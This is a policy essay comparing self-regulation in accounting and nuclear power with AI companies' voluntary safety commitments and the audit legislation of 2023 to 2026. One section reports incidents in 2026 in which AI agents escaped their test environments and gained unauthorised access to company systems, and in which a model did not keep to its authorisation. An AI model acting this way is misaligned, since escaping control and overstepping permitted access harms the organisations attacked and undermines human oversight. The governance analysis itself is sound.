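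The accounting firms also lobbied successfully. In 2000 the SEC, the federal securities regulator, proposed strict limits on selling consulting services to audit clients, because a firm that earns large consulting fees from a company has a reason to audit it leniently. After heavy lobbying by the profession and its allies in Congress, the SEC adopted weaker rules.

Enron, a large energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts and inflating its profits. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other services. A few weeks after the bankruptcy, Deloitte, another of the five largest accounting firms, published a favourable peer review of Andersen. The review did not cover the Enron audit. Peer reviewers generally left out audits involved in lawsuits, which excluded the cases most likely to reveal a failure.

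The telecommunications company WorldCom, another Andersen client, admitted to a huge accounting fraud in June 2002. The Senate passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act 99 to 0 in July, and President George W. Bush signed it on the 30th. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which registers accounting firms, inspects them, writes auditing standards and can ban firms from auditing public companies. Fees on public companies and brokers pay for the board, and the SEC oversees it. The act also banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to their audit clients.

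A system that had lasted about 25 years collapsed in eight months. In terms of the inequality, investors learned from the scandals that peer review was worth far less than they had believed, and a law became almost certain. Lobbying had worked in 2000 but achieved little in 2002. Congress might have passed a weaker law after Enron alone, but the Senate was still debating when WorldCom made its announcement, and a second disaster made opposition very hard to defend.

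About 46% of the audits that the new board inspected in 2023 had a deficiency so serious that the auditor lacked sufficient evidence for its opinion. The board deliberately picks riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. The figure also doesn't show that auditing has improved since 2002. But investors can now learn about deficiencies that a friendly competitor might have overlooked.

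Accounting firms that reviewed one another's work had the expertise to do so and were few enough to know one another well. But each firm had reason to be lenient, because it knew a competitor would soon review its work and a harsh report might have damaged the whole profession's reputation. Their record supports the worry that AI developers would be too lenient if they tested one another's models.

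### Nuclear operators and their inspectors

The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979 threatened every American company that operated a reactor. That December, the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which still exists. Its teams, which include experienced staff from other companies' plants, visit and grade each plant about every two years. Chief executives hear the grades in front of their peers, and a poor grade can also raise a plant's insurance premiums.

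Joseph Rees, a political scientist, gives a largely favourable account of INPO in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to nuclear operators' belief that another serious accident at any plant could close every plant. King and Lenox compare INPO with Responsible Care and find that INPO had several advantages. It had fewer members, and they competed less with one another because the government regulated electricity markets, so a company lost little by helping another with its safety problems. AI developers are also few, but they compete fiercely for customers and staff, and sharing a useful safety technique may reveal how a company builds its models.

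INPO also had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors and can shut them down. Rees called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". According to King and Lenox, INPO had twice given the commission its assessment of a plant. The commission then did its own inspection and, in one case, ordered a shutdown. FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, has a similar relationship with the SEC.

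The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much this backing mattered. INPO criticised the plant's management for years, but the owner did not fix the problems. In 1987 the commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company's directors how badly their executives had performed, and several executives left. Pressure from other operators had achieved little before the regulator acted, but it helped to decide what changed afterwards.

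INPO's effect on safety is harder to establish. Researchers could compare members of Responsible Care with other chemical companies, but every American nuclear operator belongs to INPO. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger observe that it is difficult to identify the effect of a programme that almost every firm in an industry joined at the same time. No American reactor has had an accident as severe as Three Mile Island since 1979. But the commission also tightened its rules after that accident, and operators gained experience, so this record can't be attributed to INPO alone.

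Even together, INPO and the commission failed to catch dangerous corrosion in time at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002, workers there found that acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the cooling water.

INPO keeps its plant reports confidential, and in 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the commission to withhold copies that INPO had given it voluntarily. Secrecy may encourage staff to speak honestly to the inspectors, but it also prevents the public from checking whether the grades are fair. That is easier to accept when a strong public regulator like the commission does its own inspections and publishes most of its findings. If an AI body copied INPO's secrecy without a similar regulator, the public would have to trust the developers entirely.

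### Conditions for lasting and for working

Nobody can establish necessary conditions from so few industries, especially when they differ in so many ways. The theory and the cases point to five that matter, though some do more to keep a scheme alive than to make it effective:

- A credible threat of law gets an industry to start regulating itself and discourages it from stopping. Accountants and nuclear operators both acted under such a threat. It does less to make firms keep their promises, because outsiders may relax once the firms have made them.
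- Sanctions on members matter mostly for whether a scheme works. Without them, the worst firms can join for the protection, as heavy polluters did in the chemical industry. Strong sanctions can shorten a voluntary scheme's life if members are free to leave, so membership may have to be compulsory.
- Having few firms makes it easier for them to watch one another and agree on rules. It also makes it easier for them to agree to be lenient. The largest accounting firms were a much smaller group than the chemical companies, but their peer reviews still failed.
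- Visible failures make it costly for a firm to neglect its promises, which helps a scheme work. They can also destroy a scheme that has been failing quietly. Where outsiders can't see failures, a useless scheme may last a long time.
- Government backing can help with both. A regulator that inspects firms itself and can shut them down gives an industry body's advice some force and gives the public a reason to tolerate the body. A government that merely endorses the scheme may help it to last without making anyone safer.

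## AI self-regulation under test, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 the AI industry had some of the conditions that had helped self-regulation elsewhere. There were few frontier developers, senators were discussing a licensing agency, and the White House endorsed the companies' safety promises. But nobody could punish companies for breaking those promises, and outsiders could see few of their failures. The chemical industry ran a scheme with similar weaknesses for years without reducing its members' pollution.

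### Promises without penalties

The White House commitments of 2023 had eight parts, including internal and external testing, protection of model weights, and public reports on what each model could do. The companies said they would keep to them until laws covered the same issues. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked how well 16 signatories had kept the commitments by the end of 2024. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. Two researchers independently answered every question for every company, using only what the company had published. They agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the rest.

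The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, and Apple, which signed about a year after the others, came last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, but that can't be right. Only five companies scored anything and none got full marks, so the average could not have exceeded 21%.)

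These scores measure what companies disclosed, and a company with excellent security may have good reasons not to disclose it. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. Other scores are too generous. Fourteen of the 16 companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, although half of the 16 didn't make models that produce either. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse.

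Companies did best where a promise suited their business. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which they would have wanted to advertise anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic tested for all the dangers the commitments named, and only they had agreements giving the government access to their models. Wang and colleagues also did not measure what companies did before they signed. A company that was already inviting outside testers in 2022 would score the same as one that started because of its promise, so even a high score is weak evidence that the commitments changed anything.

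At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies each promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep the risk below those thresholds. Publishing a framework is the easiest part of the promise to keep and the easiest for outsiders to check, but eight of the 20 signatories had not done so by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

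*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks that companies had published against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. Most companies could have promised far more by copying their competitors, since a framework that combined the best provision on each criterion would have scored 54%. The researchers worked for SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies and helped to develop the standard they applied. They rated only the written promises, and a company may do more or less than it promises.

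Promises about outside checks varied widely. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90% for committing to annual external audits. Anthropic scored 75% for promising roughly yearly reviews of whether it followed its procedures, but not of whether they worked. None of the 12 companies promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. This gap later affected a real evaluation, when METR accepted OpenAI's right to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

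Companies could also weaken a promise after making it. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards. In August it revised this to say only that it "may" show outside testers unredacted versions of its publications. California was then considering SB 53, which allows the state to fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. Such a law makes a firm promise financially riskier than a vague one, but there is no evidence that xAI changed its wording for that reason.

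### The 2026 safety index

A more recent assessment, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers nine companies and draws on evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts used 37 indicators to grade the companies in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI's average was 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral all failed.

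The table shows the index beside the two earlier studies. The columns measure different things, so a fall from left to right doesn't mean a company got worse.

| Company | White House commitments kept, by end of 2024 (Wang and colleagues) | Score for promising an outside audit (Stelling and colleagues) | Overall grade, July 2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 50% | C |
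| Anthropic | 80% | 75% | C+ |
| Google (including DeepMind) | 77% | 10% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 10% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 10% | D+ |
| xAI | Did not sign | 10% | F |

According to the index, almost no company had a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations. OpenAI and Google DeepMind offered to pay their outside testers. OpenAI also disclosed that outsiders finished testing only after "some period of broad internal use" of the model. No company had run a trial comparing how well people carried out a dangerous task with and without its flagship model's help.

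The institute is a safety group that campaigns for binding rules, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that several of the index's reviewers share the institute's worries about advanced AI. A less worried panel might have ranked the companies in the same order but given them higher grades, so the ranking is more reliable than the grades. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies whose models anyone can download, because their customers add the safeguards. That may excuse some of Mistral's low marks, but a company with open models can still publish a safety framework, and the institute found none from Mistral.

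The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. Meanwhile, the companies were publishing fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in Europe and the United States. The threat of enforcement seems to have improved the documents without stopping companies from dropping their most demanding promises.

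### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, contained the best-known of these promises. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, the policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

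Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that promise. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, it also said the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now includes outside review of its risk reports, an appendix on competitors, and safety recommendations for the whole industry. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic doesn't commit to following those recommendations on its own.

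In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the critic thezvi wrote that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would now rely on arguments it judged reasonable. He still thought it more honest to drop a promise openly than to break it quietly later. A reviewer for the index was harsher, saying that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". That gives Anthropic too much of the blame. Stelling and colleagues had already found that Google DeepMind's revised framework allowed it to justify a release by comparing the added risk with what competitors were doing. Anthropic's own earlier policy had also reserved the right to lower its safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones.

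Whether a company should pause alone depends on how dangerous it is compared with its competitors. Suppose three developers are about to release powerful models, and each release has an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is about 27%, and if one company pauses, it falls to 19%. But if the company that pauses was unusually careful, with only a 2% chance, its pause lowers the total only from 20.6% to 19%. If its customers then move to the other two, and their larger scale raises the risk from each to 11%, the total rises to 20.8%, slightly higher than if the company had not paused.

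Anthropic's argument therefore holds only if its own models are much safer than its rivals' or its presence at the frontier makes those rivals safer. Anthropic is a poor judge of both claims because it has a financial interest in their being true. However, it acted consistently with its stated reason in June, when it asked for compulsory testing of all developers. It also held back its Mythos model that spring, after dropping the pledge, so it still showed some restraint without the formal commitment.

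Financial commitments make a long pause in training harder. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) cites an estimate by the news site The Information that Anthropic signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the 11 months to August 2026. If that were spread evenly over ten years, a hypothetical period, it would come to about $1 billion a week. Anthropic could still use the computers to serve customers during a pause, but it would lose some of the revenue it expected from better models.

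The change is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all signed and which made no exception for competitors' actions. But each company sets its own thresholds and can raise them to avoid breaking the promise. It can also revise its framework whenever it likes. By the end of May, Anthropic had issued three more versions of its policy, making four in about three months. It published marked-up comparisons alongside the last three, which helps outsiders see what changed.

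The small number of frontier developers should make a joint limit easier to agree on. Six of them belong to the Frontier Model Forum, and those six scored highest on the White House commitments, averaging 74% against 41% for the other companies. Membership may have helped, although the six also had the most advanced models and more reason to publish safety documents. The forum announced in February 2026 that its members had shared information about threats and vulnerabilities, but it didn't say which members or what kinds of incident.

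AI companies can share information much more easily than they can agree to pause development. In mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of a pause, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support one. According to the Future of Life Institute, each would act only if leading companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under rules that everyone could verify. None specified what would trigger the pause, what would end it, or who would decide. A dozen companies may be few enough to monitor one another, but their governments don't trust each other, and no company wants to stop first.

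### The incidents of summer 2026

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing escaped their test environments and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No person directed the individual steps. Rosenbacke and colleagues, citing a report by a United Nations scientific panel, write that OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its significance until an audit in July. According to OpenAI's incident report, Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out.

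Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own tests. It found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The Future of Life Institute also mentions an incident at Alibaba in which an agent acted without permission. The institute's reviewers thought Alibaba had handled it properly.

These disclosures are evidence both for and against self-regulation. Anthropic looked for its own failures and published them, though no outsider forced it to. But it looked only after OpenAI's disclosure, and OpenAI's case became public because the agents had attacked another company, which noticed. If the agents had damaged only OpenAI's systems, outsiders might have learned of it much later or not at all.

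The Anthropic cases also suggest that outside evaluators might learn more from a right to see a company's existing records than from a right to test the finished model for 30 days. Anthropic found four cases in 141,000 records, or about one in 35,000. If each test run had that chance of going wrong, an evaluator who ran 1,000 new tests would have less than a 3% chance of seeing even one such failure. An evaluator with access to the existing records could search all of them, as Anthropic did.

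But opponents of mandates can point out that testing itself led to these break-ins. In Anthropic's cases, the models escaped from an environment that a third party ran. A law that required much more testing without setting security standards for it could cause more such incidents. The OpenAI agents, however, were in the company's own training and tests, which it would have run without any mandate.

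### What changed after July

A disaster can end self-regulation, as the accounting scandals did in 2002, but the dates only partly support the view that the summer's incidents caused the recent movement towards compulsory audits.

| | Before the July disclosures | After them |
|---|---|---|
| States | Illinois legislature passes yearly audits in May; governor signs on 6 July | California passes two laws on voluntary verifiers and registered auditors in September |
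| OpenAI | Endorses the Illinois audits in May; publishes a federal plan with outside assessment in June | Calls for mandatory national rules on 9 September; backs federal audits on 15 September |
| Anthropic | Proposes compulsory tests and a power to block releases in June | Promises outside evaluators employee-like access in September |
| Congress | Draft bill with audits twice a year in June | FRONTIER Act and AI Kill Switch Act in July; American AI Security Act in November |
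| White House | Voluntary testing order in June | Voluntary accord on controls and auditors in September |

The incidents can't explain the Illinois law. OpenAI's agents were already misbehaving in May, but the legislators didn't know that when they voted. OpenAI's support for a specific federal audit requirement came after the incidents, so they may have influenced it. But OpenAI had endorsed similar audits in Illinois and published its federal plan before the attack became public. The incidents probably weren't the original cause of its support, but made it more willing to commit and less able to back out.

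The AI incidents may have had more effect on what legislators wanted to regulate. Illinois requires audits of whether a company follows its own framework. Several later proposals concern agents that escape control or companies that can't shut a system down. Congress had enacted none of these proposals by December, whereas it passed accounting reform seven months after Enron's bankruptcy. In Enron's case, investors had lost huge sums and Congress already regulated company accounts. The AI incidents did much less damage that voters could see, and Congress had no law on frontier models to strengthen.

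### Training pauses and a withheld model

The companies also chose to pause some of their work after the incidents. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused, for two weeks, some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic reported on 31 August that it had halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking skills and paused some riskier kinds of training for several weeks.

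In September OpenAI disclosed more incidents and announced a broader pause in training and testing its most capable models with access to outside tools. It said it would resume training only when confident it had enough additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

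These decisions count against the view that voluntary safety measures are only for show. OpenAI found a problem in internal tests and gave up a planned product because of it. The decisions also weaken Anthropic's reason for dropping its pledge, since both companies stopped some valuable work without waiting for their rivals to do the same. But a pause of a few weeks reduces a company's lead by a few weeks, while the old pledge might have required Anthropic to stop for as long as it took to develop adequate safeguards.

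OpenAI also had commercial reasons to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. Few businesses would want an agent that exceeds its instructions, and another attack on an outside company could have led to lawsuits. Chemical companies were likewise better at preventing explosions, which were expensive for them, than at reducing pollution. A harder test of self-regulation would be a reliable model that customers liked but that could also help someone make a biological weapon.

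Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a useful standard for judging such decisions. A company should name the person who can stop a system, give a date and a number that others can check, and show that someone has used or tested the power to stop. OpenAI and Anthropic have now used that power, but they decided for themselves when to stop, what the stop covered and when the danger had passed. Rost, who rated six ways of governing AI, gave companies' voluntary commitments a failing grade for accountability, partly because no outside body could make a company justify or reverse such a decision. The ratings are his alone, and he acknowledges that they may reflect weak institutions as much as the difficulty of overseeing very capable models.

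The government did have some power to intervene. In June, the Commerce Department cited national security and made Anthropic suspend its Fable model. The possibility of another such order gives companies a reason to act first. But nuclear operators' self-regulation was backed by a commission that inspected every plant under published rules. The government doesn't regularly inspect AI companies, so they have less reason to be careful about problems that officials are unlikely to notice.

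### Quiet politics

Voters can also make a threat of regulation more believable. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper argues that organised business usually wins on issues that most voters ignore. He studied hostile takeover rules in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. Managers cared a great deal about whether outsiders could buy their companies against their wishes, while most voters had no opinion. Politicians therefore had little to gain from learning the details and relied on the managers' expertise.

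Once voters pay attention, a politician can win support by opposing business, and expert lobbying becomes less valuable. Advertising can still help, but it has to persuade people who already care. Culpepper's theory therefore predicts that developers will have more influence over an audit bill while few people are following it.

Salience can differ within a single bill, since voters may care whether a state regulates AI but know nothing about who chooses the auditor. California legislators removed the audit clause from SB 53 and greatly weakened AB 1405's limit on auditors taking jobs with their clients before the bills became law. In both cases, a governor could still announce a new AI safety law, and few voters would have noticed the changes. This fits Culpepper's theory, although legislators may also have changed the clauses because they thought them unworkable.

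Polls show broad public support for regulation but seldom measure support for outside testing separately. Nearly 80% of voters in the 2024 YouGov poll supported SB 1047, but the bill did much more than require audits, so the result doesn't show how many people wanted audits. It also doesn't show whether the issue would have changed anyone's vote, and politicians can safely ignore even a widely held opinion if it doesn't affect how people vote.

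### What the 2026 exit polls measured

By November 2026, AI was affecting how people voted. In one exit poll, cited by Crowell & Moring, 56% of voters rated AI and data centres together as at least a major influence on how they voted for Congress. Two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll thought AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit.

The 56% figure combines two issues, AI itself and data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI models. People who live near data centres worry about electricity bills, water and land, and a voter could oppose one without having any view on whether a model might help with a cyberattack. The answers don't show how many of the 56% were thinking mainly about data centres and how many mainly about AI itself.

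If 56% of voters called the issue important and 67% expected AI to do society more harm than good, the two groups add up to 123%, so between 23% and 56% of voters must have held both views. Neither question covered independent audits, and "harm" could mean lost jobs, greater inequality or damage to children as easily as a dangerous, untested model.

Voters' clearest demands were about data centres, which forty-three cities voted to restrict. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bipartisan bill that would change federal permit rules and protect electricity customers from some of the costs of data centres. No bill requiring audits of frontier models had reached that stage. Legislators can therefore respond to part of the public's concern about AI without deciding who may test a model.

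Public anger about data centres may still have helped to elect people who want model testing, even if few of their voters asked for it. William Lawrence, a newly elected representative from Michigan, campaigned mainly against local data centres and also called for a pause in AI development. Manny Rutinel and Scott Wiener, who wrote major AI laws in Colorado and California, also won House seats. Lau and colleagues report that in November more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI safety caucus, which plans to help write bills and respond when AI systems malfunction.

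Alex Jacquez of the progressive advocacy group Groundwork Collective, quoted by NDTV Profit, expected legislators to fear voters more than AI industry spending. He supports stricter rules, so he had reason to read the election that way. His prediction is most plausible for a public vote on whether to require audits, and less so for a committee decision on how long an auditor must wait before taking a job with a client, which very few voters will follow.
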